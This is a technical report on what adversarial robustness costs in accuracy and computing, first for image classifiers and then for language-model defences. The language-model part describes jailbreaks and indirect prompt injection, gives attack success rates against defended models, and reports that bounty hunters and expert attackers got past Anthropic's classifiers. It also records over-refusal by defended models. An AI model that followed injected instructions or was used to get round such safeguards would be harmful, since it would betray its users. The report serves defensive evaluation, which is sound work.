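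One attempt to reduce the loss of accuracy used dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of one robust method from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. A standard model with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.7%, only 1.5 points higher than the robust method's. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of any robust method with dropout was 86.4%, which is 7.5 points below the standard model's 93.9%.

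### How more data reduces the loss

Adding correct examples to a training set can make a model less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a linear model that has three weights. Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and some third value, and the only training example reveals the third. The learning method picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the other two to 0, which is wrong for the first weight and happens to be right for the second.

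A new, correctly labelled example shows only that the first two weights sum to 1, so the method sets each to 0.5. This halves the error on the first weight but introduces an error on the second. The total error rises if the inputs' variance in the second direction is more than three times their variance in the first.

Attacked copies of training pictures can have the same effect. Their labels are correct, but they force the model to fit fine detail around each picture, and a model trained on too few pictures may then fit the overall pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the accuracy lost to adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, and they suggest it could disappear with unlimited data. The earlier *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports the same pattern in a simulated problem whose correct answer is a staircase. With few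 examples, a straight line comes close everywhere, while a model that must stay flat around each example makes errors between examples.

The extra pictures don't need human labels. In robust self-training, a standard model first labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and a new model then learns from these and the original labelled pictures through adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled pictures and tested against 20-step PGD at 8/255. All the networks in the table have the same architecture.

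| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The additional pictures raised the robust model's clean accuracy by 4.5 points and its robust accuracy by almost 13. They also helped the standard model, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The loss fell from 7.9 points to 4.6, so limited data explained a good part of it but perhaps not all.

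Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training eliminates the loss of accuracy in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data and a true rule whose output the attacks don't change. None of these conditions is certain to hold for neural networks trained on photographs. The loss also depends on the attack. When the attacker could rotate and shift pictures instead of changing their colour values, robust training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

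Tsipras and colleagues saw what looks like the opposite trend, a benefit to clean accuracy when data were scarce that turned into a loss as the training set grew. The two results may describe different stages in the growth of the training set. In a theoretical analysis by Min and others (2020), cited by Raghunathan and colleagues, the loss under a weak attacker first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss persists even with infinite data. Nobody knows whether real photographs behave this way or, if they do, how many it would take for the loss to disappear.

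### When adversarial training also lowers robustness

With very little training data, adversarial training can produce a less robust network than standard training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures by covering a 2-by-2-pixel square. Under this attack, the adversarially trained network made more mistakes than the standard one when the training set was small, but fewer when it was large. They saw the same problem with small collections of bird pictures when the attacker blurred or darkened the bird.

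A model fails under attack either because it was already wrong about the unaltered picture or because the attack changes its answer. Adversarial training reduces the second kind of failure, but when training data is scarce, it can add so many mistakes on unaltered pictures that the total number of failures under attack rises.

Clarysse and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier with more features than training examples, where one feature determines the label and the rest are noise. Training against attacks on the informative feature in effect moves the two classes closer together along it. The feature then looks less useful, so the classifier relies more on accidental patterns in the noise. Error under attack rises with the attack budget used in training.

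The result applies to attacks that remove information about the class. It doesn't show that adversarial training backfires against the imperceptible changes used to produce most of the field's reported figures. But a deployer who wants protection from stickers, blur or poor light and has only a small labelled dataset should test whether adversarial training helps at all.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

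Adversarial training in its basic form counts only the loss on attacked pictures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a method called TRADES that lets developers decide how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from an exact identity. The error rate under attack equals the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES gives each part its own term:

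$$\min_{f}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,L\big(f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}\,L\big(f(x),\,f(x')\big)\right]$$

The first term measures how far the model's output for the unaltered picture x is from the correct label y. The second measures how much an attacker can change that output by replacing x with any picture x′ within the budget. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on keeping the output stable. The second term doesn't use the label, so the method is easy to use with unlabelled pictures as well.

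Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of 1/λ and tested it with 20-step PGD at about 8/255. The table shows five of these values.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the setting increases, each additional point of robust accuracy requires a steadily larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. A deployer who expects few attacks might therefore prefer a low setting to either extreme. On MNIST, a much easier task, clean accuracy varied by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range of settings.

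Developers can also choose how much accuracy to lose with plain adversarial training, by changing the budget they train with. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that training with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255 gave clean accuracies of 93.1%, 91.1%, 88.5% and 84.1% on CIFAR-10. Against attacks of 8/255, the same networks' accuracies were 20.5%, 28.7%, 36.6% and 43.1%. Neither approach offers high robustness without some loss of clean accuracy.

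### What the methods of 2026 gain

Three methods published in 2026 try to improve the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The table compares each with the robust training method it builds on or replaces, using CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each entry lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy. Rows with different networks or attacks are not comparable.

| Method | Network | Earlier method | New method | Attack |
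|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT | PreActResNet-18 | 82.09% / 50.72% | 82.76% / 51.65% | AutoAttack |
| SAFT | ViT-B | 85.04% / 41.16% | 82.55% / 41.61% | AutoAttack |
| Threat Conditional Network, fixed at 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 84.07% / 43.10% | 87.44% / 45.16% | 20-step PGD |

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that weakening the training attacks on pictures near a decision boundary barely affected robustness but could improve clean accuracy. Its method, RAAT, therefore attacks these pictures more gently. RAAT also blends two attacked versions of the same picture and trains the model to give the blend an answer halfway between its answers to the unattacked versions, or nearer to one if the blend is uneven. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a strong method from 2023, raised clean accuracy by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 0.9 points. Clean accuracy was still roughly 12 points below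 the 95% that a similar network reaches with ordinary training.

In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) present SAFT, which starts with a model trained in the standard way and adjusts only the roughly 5% of its weights that matter most under attack. Although most of the original model stayed the same, clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 82.6%, further than when adversarial training adjusted every weight. Combined with TRADES, SAFT reached 87.0% clean and 41.0% robust accuracy, compared with 86.2% and 41.4% for TRADES on all weights. Wang, Ding and Wang state that the trade-off "is not eliminated".

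None of the three closes the accuracy gap at the standard budget. The most robust leaderboard models come closer on CIFAR-10, but they depend on far more training images.

The Threat Conditional Network of Hou and Liu appears to come closest to avoiding the loss, with a clean accuracy of 93.9% compared with 95.1% for a standard model. It takes the attacker's budget as an additional input and adjusts its internal signals accordingly. It reaches 93.9% only when that input is set to zero, and if an attacker then uses the full 8/255, its accuracy drops to 11.7%. With the input fixed at 8/255, its accuracy under attack is 45.2%, but its clean accuracy falls to 87.4%, almost eight points below the standard model's. To get both the higher clean accuracy and the robustness, a deployer would need to know which inputs are attacks before classifying them, a problem Hou and Liu leave to future work.

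## How much more computing does a robust model need?

Computing is the second cost of a robust model, and counting passes through the network during training gives a good estimate of it.

### What each attack step adds

An ordinary training step sends a batch of pictures forward through the network to get its answers, then works backward from the errors to find how each weight should change. One PGD step needs the same two passes, but the backward pass finds how each colour value should change. An attack of K steps therefore adds K pairs of passes to the pair that updates the weights, so adversarial training needs roughly K + 1 times as much computing as standard training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives this rule and reports training times for a wide network that can be used to check it.

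| Data | Attack steps | K + 1 | Standard training | Adversarial training | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8 | 780 min | 5,418 min | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 3 | 811 min | 2,053 min | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 8 | 811 min | 5,157 min | 6.4 |

All three ratios are a little below K + 1, probably because an attack step takes less computing than a training step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a backward pass takes about as much computing as two forward passes when it must find changes to the weights, but only as much as one when it finds changes to the picture alone. A standard training step then takes as much computing as three forward passes and an attack step as much as two, so seven-step training should take 17/3, or 5.7, times as much as standard training.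 The measured ratios lie between this finer estimate and K + 1.

Software that calculates the weight changes at every attack step, although it needs them only once, should come closer to K + 1. The timings in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) fit the K + 1 rule almost exactly. One run through the CIFAR-10 training set took 13.1 seconds with a single pair of passes per batch, 25.4 seconds (1.9 times as long) with a one-step attack and 104.9 seconds (8.0 times as long) with a seven-step attack.

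The most robust CIFAR-10 models usually train against ten-step attacks. The simple rule gives a multiplier of 11, but Bartoldson and colleagues count 9. They use TRADES, which compares the model's outputs for the attacked and unaltered pictures, and they add up the work in forward passes:

- ten attack steps at 2 passes each, plus 1 pass on the unaltered picture, make 21;
- the weight update needs 2 forward passes, one for each version of the picture, and a backward pass over both that costs 4, which makes 6.

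The total is 27, compared with 3 for a standard training step.

### Could robust training cost 100 or 1,000 times as much?

Raff and colleagues give a far higher estimate, writing that robust training "can easily be 100 times to over 1000 times as expensive computationally". They cite only the paper by Mądry and colleagues for this. The sentence appears in both their 2023 preprint and the version published in 2025.

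The cited work doesn't support those figures. A multiplier of 100 would require 99 attack steps for every weight update. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps, a multiplier of about 8. Wong and colleagues used 40 steps to train small networks on handwritten digits, a multiplier of 41. Shafahi and colleagues put the usual multiplier at 3 to 30. Mądry and colleagues ran attacks from 100,000 random starting points, but only to test a finished model on a few pictures.

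Raff and colleagues add that some companies must retrain every quarter. This raises the cost of standard and robust models by the same factor, so it can't explain a higher ratio between them. They put the cost of training a standard model at between $40 and $100,000. At the upper figure, a robust model would cost $800,000 with a multiplier of 8 and $100 million with a multiplier of 1,000.

The ratio does exceed 1,000 when the most robust CIFAR-10 model is compared with a typical standard one. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) puts one forward pass through WideResNet-28-10, a common wide network, at 10.5 billion arithmetic operations. Standard training that goes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures 100 times would then take about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues took more than 10²¹, at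 least 6,000 times as many. The attacks account for only a factor of nine. The rest comes from 100 times as many training examples and a much larger network, and a deployer who accepts less robustness can do without both.

A fair multiplier for ordinary adversarial training is therefore between 3 and 11, depending on the number of attack steps. This correction doesn't affect Raff and colleagues' main argument, because their first break-even formula leaves out training costs.

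### How free and single-step training save computing

Shafahi and colleagues removed almost all of the extra computing by using each backward pass twice. The pass that finds how the weights should change can also find how the picture should change, with very little additional work. Their "free" training updates the weights and moves the attack one step at the same time. It trains on each batch m times in a row to give the attack several steps, and goes through the training set only 1/m as often to keep the total work constant. Each new batch starts with the picture changes left over from the previous batch.

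The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 min |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.4% | 816 min |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 40.7% | 800 min |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 min |

On CIFAR-10, free training with m = 8 took five minutes longer than standard training. The resulting network was about as robust as one trained with seven-step PGD, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower. On CIFAR-100, the same setting beat seven-step PGD on both robustness and clean accuracy. The team also trained an ImageNet model in two days on four graphics processors, where earlier groups had used 53 and 128. Free training therefore saves computing, but its CIFAR-10 model was still nine points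 below the standard model in clean accuracy.

Free training looks worse in a later comparison that used a stronger attack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than twenty methods, using no extra data, and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack. Free training took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10 and reached 75.2% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy. The best version of PGD training, which averages the network's weights during training, took 7,027 seconds and reached 82.4% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy. Free training took 72% less time, but its clean accuracy was seven percentage points lower and its robust accuracy six points lower.

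Wong and colleagues revisited the one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found to be a poor substitute for PGD, and changed where it begins. When it began at the unaltered picture, the trained network had 85.2% clean accuracy and no robustness against PGD. When it began at a random point within the budget, clean accuracy was 85.3% and robust accuracy was 44.0%. A slightly longer step raised robust accuracy to 46.1% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.8%. Each pass through the data takes about twice as much computing as in standard training.

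Wong and colleagues used a one-step attack to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy in six minutes, compared with 80 hours for the original PGD method. Most of that saving came from a training schedule with far fewer passes through the data and from faster, less precise arithmetic. With the same improvements, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack saved a factor of about 2.8. The faster schedule and arithmetic speed up standard training too, so they do little to change how much more computing robust training needs than standard training. Given 69 minutes, PGD reached 50.7% robust accuracy, which the one-step method did not match.

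### Why single-step training can suddenly fail

Single-step training sometimes collapses. Within about one epoch (one run through the training set), accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, while clean accuracy stays high and accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. A developer who tests only with the attack used in training would think the network had improved. Wong and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting. They could trigger it just by lengthening the attack step from 10/255 to 16/255, which cut robust accuracy from 46.1% to zero. Checking a few training pictures with PGD and stopping at the first sign of collapse preserved robust accuracy of about 40%, but the network had not finished learning and its clean accuracy was only 71%.

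*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse to the fixed length of the attack step. If every training attack changes the picture by the same large amount, the network can learn to classify correctly at that distance but not between it and the original picture. One collapsed network did well against one-step attacks of 6/255 but badly against those of 2/255, although a smaller change should be easier to withstand. PGD finds this weak region because it moves in small steps.

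The warning signal compares two gradients that training already computes, one at the attack's starting point and one at the attacked picture. If the loss changes evenly between the two points, the gradients point in nearly the same direction. As the network's outputs start to change unevenly around the attack, the directions diverge. In one run, the signal began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against PGD and the one-step attack visibly separated.

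SORA, their training method, uses these gradients to set the next attack's maximum step, making it shorter where the loss curves sharply. It also draws a random step for each colour value, up to that maximum, so the network can't adapt to a single distance. It uses each estimate on the next batch, which avoids extra passes. The table compares SORA with two earlier single-step methods on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

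| Method | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.9% / 1.9% | 49.4% / 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% / 1.9% | 48.3% / 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% / 35.5% | 57.3% / 18.6% |

Both older methods work on CIFAR-10, where SORA used the longest permitted step almost throughout. The field's most popular test was apparently too easy to expose the problem. Teymourian and colleagues searched for settings that would make the older methods work on PathMNIST, but found either none or ones that did much worse on other data. Such a search can quickly erase a fast method's advantage, because four trial runs at twice the computing of standard training use as much as one seven-step PGD run at eight times.

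Pan and Yao also found that results can vary widely between identical runs. One single-step method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% robust accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Another, NuAT, almost matched the best PGD version on CIFAR-10 but fell to 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD reached 26.9%. The steadiest alternative was LIET, which came within half a point of PGD or slightly exceeded it on three datasets and took 33% to 40% as long. Pan and Yao helped to develop LIET, so a test by another group would be useful.

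### How much computing high robustness takes

These methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing alone has done surprisingly little to raise that level.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 models, varying the network size, the number of attack steps, the loss function, the length of training and the use of synthetic pictures. They divided the runs into groups by the number of operations used, took the most robust model in each group and fitted a curve:

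$$\text{robust accuracy} = C \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

The exponent is only 0.01, so ten times as much computing multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computing. That figure is very rough, because rounding the exponent to two decimals could change it more than a hundredfold. Electricity use grew almost in proportion to computing, with an exponent of 0.95.

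The curve describes one family of training recipes. Its best model had 60.1% robust accuracy, well below the 71% that others had already achieved, and none of the runs used more than a million synthetic pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues found that extra computing helped more when training included these pictures. They also failed to reproduce a published result of 63.6% robust accuracy. The same recipe gave them 59.9%, even after they had carefully checked their code and settings. They ran each setup only once, so chance may explain part of the gap.

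Bartoldson and colleagues made the quantity and quality of synthetic pictures part of the calculation. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million pictures and fitted the loss L as

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. Better synthetic pictures, meaning ones more like real photographs, lower E and change B.

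According to the formula, the most efficient approach with good synthetic data is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The previous record model was too large for its training budget, and a network less than a third of its size was almost one point more robust with the same budget. The largest run, on 500 million examples, reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy.

But even with unlimited perfect data, the fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their largest run, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust, and it assumes the training methods of 2024. Even the 73.7% may be too high, since huge synthetic collections can resemble the test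 pictures closely enough to inflate scores, as Pan and Yao point out. Still, two studies using different methods both found that additional computing brings small gains.

Later work has measured other kinds of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger lowered it by 13.4%. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style, but none used the network's gradients, so the result is weak evidence about worst-case attacks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies classifiers built from language models, which are trained to resist attacks after a first stage of training that uses much more computing. As the models grew, the computing needed to resist one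 type of attack fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of that used in the first stage.

### Attacked pictures that people also get wrong

The plateau near 90% seems to come partly from the test. An attack at 8/255 is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether it did for the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, labelled the attacked pictures.

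The people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals. If they had correctly labelled all 7,371 attacked pictures that the model got right, their average over the whole test set would have been 90.5%, almost exactly where the fitted curve levels off.

The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid, because fewer than two of the four labellers chose the original label and none chose it with high confidence. Some of these pictures no longer show any clear object, and others clearly show an object from the wrong class. In 39% of the 727, most labellers made the same mistake as the model. Attacks on standard networks rarely make a picture invalid. Robust networks are harder to fool, and earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks built on them also fool people more easily.

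Without the invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%. The remaining 17-point gap comes from the model's errors. The human figures rely on only three labellers, all from the research team and with a stake in the result. The attacks also targeted the network, so these figures don't show how people would do against attacks designed for them. Still, a buyer should not expect any model to score 100% on this test, and some of the computing used to gain the last few points would go into matching labels that are no longer right.

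### Defences that cost more for every input

An adversarially trained network needs extra computing only during training. Once trained, it labels a picture with one forward pass, just like a standard network of the same size. Some other defences, the best known being randomised smoothing, also need extra computing for every input.

Smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, has the network label each copy and returns the most common label. In exchange, it offers a mathematical guarantee. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change with a combined (ℓ2) size r can alter the answer as long as

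$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, for example, p must exceed 61%. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the defender must estimate it from a sample big enough to rule out a lucky result.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) used 2,000 forward passes for each ImageNet picture, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to establish the guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical number as tens of thousands. *RRISE* (2026) cites a time of about 110 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, measured for *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). At that speed, a million pictures would take about three and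 a half years.

Smoothing's extra computing soon exceeds that of adversarial training. By the K + 1 rule, seven-step adversarial training that goes through CIFAR-10 100 times needs about 105 million more forward passes than standard training. At 2,000 passes per picture, smoothing uses that many after labelling about 52,500 pictures. Smoothing also gives limited protection. The leaderboard's attacker may move every colour value of a typical ImageNet input by 4/255, a change with a combined size of about 6, which is far beyond a guarantee of 0.14.

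Researchers have found several ways to reduce the number of passes. Some methods stop sampling once the estimate is stable, or take fewer samples for easy pictures. Lin and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a direct calculation, and report cutting computing almost tenfold with stronger guarantees. Zargarbashi and colleagues observe that most inputs are not attacks, so fully checking each one wastes computing. They instead run a quick check, tuned on unlabelled pictures, on one noisy copy of the input. They use the full check only if the quick one fails, or leave it out entirely.

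| Method on ImageNet | Forward passes per picture | Pictures certified |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Quick check, then smoothing if it fails | 829 | 72.4% |
| Quick check only | 51 | 56.1% |

The quick check's guarantee is weaker than smoothing's. Smoothing's guarantee applies to each certified picture, with high statistical confidence. The quick check guarantees only that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs will pass the check even though an attack has changed their label. That average assumes the original pictures resemble those used for tuning. An attacker who can choose which picture to alter may look for one that the check gets wrong.

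## What do defences for language models cost?

Robust image classifiers mislabel more images and take longer to train than ordinary ones. A defended language model may instead refuse harmless requests, reason less well or leave tasks unfinished, and some defences need extra computing for every request rather than during training.

Researchers study two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text for someone else. Neither has an agreed perturbation budget, because the attacker can write anything. Researchers therefore report attack success, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, and this figure depends heavily on which attacks they try.

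Refusals need a separate test because ordinary tests can completely miss that a defence makes a model refuse more harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences for diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes. With two of the defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, maths and programming questions, but their refusal rates on XSTest rose by 8 and 16 percentage points.

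### Adversarial training of the model itself

As with images, developers attack the model during training and teach it to respond correctly. The attack step is harder with text because a token (a word or part of a word) can't be changed by a tiny amount, as a colour value can. It can only be swapped for another token, so the computer must try many swaps. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2, an early method of this kind, took 16 hours on eight processors for a model with seven billion weights, at an estimated cost of $192.

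Cheaper methods change the numbers that the model computes from text. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Continuous adversarial training shifts embeddings in small gradient steps, as PGD does with colour values, and costs about $20. Latent adversarial training shifts the numbers in later layers and costs about $8 for the same model. But the shifted numbers usually don't match any real text, so the model trains mostly on inputs that no attacker could type.

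These methods generally minimise a sum of three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})\right]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y_s\mid\hat{x})\right]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here x̂ is a harmful request after an attack, ŷ is a harmful answer to it and y_s is a safe answer. In the last term, x and y are an ordinary request and its answer. The first two terms train the model to resist attacks, and the third is meant to keep it useful. If the ordinary examples include few harmless requests that sound dangerous, nothing in the formula stops the model from refusing those too.

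MixAT, the method that gives the 2025 paper its name, shifts the embeddings of harmful requests during training. In about half of the batches, it first replaces the requests with persuasive rewordings, and in the rest it uses the original requests.

The team tested each model on 40 harmful requests with several kinds of attack, and counted a request as broken if any attack worked. For Zephyr-7B, the share of broken requests was 100% with no defence, 77.5% after R2D2, 70% after continuous adversarial training and 15% after MixAT. The undefended model answered 98.8% of the XSTest requests, compared with 33.6% after R2D2, 50.8% after continuous adversarial training and 74.0% after MixAT. Of the three defences, R2D2 took the most computing, caused the most refusals and left the most requests open to attack, although it stopped every attack of the type used in its training.

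Training the larger Qwen2.5-32B with MixAT cost about $53 and lowered attack success from 100% to 7.5%. The share of XSTest requests the model answered also fell, from 98.8% to 47.2%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed (81.1% to 80.7%), but its score on MT-Bench, which rates replies to instructions, fell from 85.4 to 70.3. MixAT stores its changes in a small add-on to the weights, so developers can reduce these losses after training by applying the add-on at less than full strength. Strengths between half and full kept most of the robustness with little loss of usefulness.

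Answers can also get worse without becoming refusals. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) applies the continuous method to six small models and uses another language model to compare their answers with those of an older reference model. The training cut one standard attack's success rate against Mistral-7B from 74.6% to 7.4%, but it also cut the share of comparisons the model won from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5-7B's share fell by 14 points, the smallest drop of the six. A modified method restored 28 points to one model's share but lowered another's by a further 16, so a method tuned on one model may not suit another.

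XSTest scores can also mislead. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) examines two models protected by circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's internal representations. The released versions had been trained on XSTest requests. When trained without those requests, one model answered slightly fewer of them. The other answered far fewer because it had learned to produce gibberish as a defence.

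At these prices, the cost of training is little reason not to adversarially train an existing language model. But using less computing to generate the attacks can leave the model vulnerable. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, no text classifier of any size reached the target of 10% attack success when trained against a weaker attack. When a version of MixAT generated all its attacks before training, attack success on a Llama model with eight billion weights was 52.5%, compared with 25% when new attacks were generated as the model changed.

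Google DeepMind has used adversarial training on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company's researchers generated thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker, and trained the model on the pairs. In a set of 1,799 prompts, attacks built against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

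The researchers then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself. The best attack succeeded in 53.6% of email tests, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0, and in 94.6% of calendar tests, down from 100%. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had used only the older attacks. There is little evidence on how the training affected the model's usefulness. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard, but the researchers don't compare it with the same model without this training. Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information lowered the success rate in calendar tests to 6.2%, though users sometimes want an assistant to share such information.

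### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers leave the main model unchanged and add separate models that check its inputs and outputs. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language. Its chemistry rules permit explaining school-level topics and forbid helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and answers for each rule, and the team varies these by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques.

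Two classifiers learn from these examples. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer when the score crosses a threshold. The main aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that get a model to answer nearly every question in a dangerous field such as chemical or biological weapons.

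The best-known results come from two systems, and people attacked only the first, a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 participants, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours trying. No submission got the prototype to answer all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

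The second system has a longer list of permitted content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computing needed for each request. The low refusal rate was measured on a system that covered only chemical weapons and that the bounty hunters never attacked. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

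Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers had found ways to disguise a harmful request or its answer so that neither looked harmful alone. Their new classifier examines the request and answer together. This raised the computing overhead by half, so they first screen traffic with a check that needs much less computing. The check is a linear probe, which uses internal numbers the main model already calculates for every token it writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to estimate harm, and averaging over recent tokens prevents one odd word from triggering it. Only about 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to the separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

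Anthropic ran this system on live traffic for a month starting in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the normal service. It flagged 0.05% of requests. It uses 3.5% as much computing as the older classifiers, so if those still added about 24% to the computing for each request, the new system adds less than 1%.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the new design's benefit. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, their version refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the fall must come from other changes, such as different rules, training or thresholds. The saving in computing is better supported, because the team compared both designs directly.

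Attackers found one serious weakness in the new system and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found 13 serious weaknesses in the rebuilt older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have found about four in 198,000, so finding only one is encouraging but weak evidence that the new system is better. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

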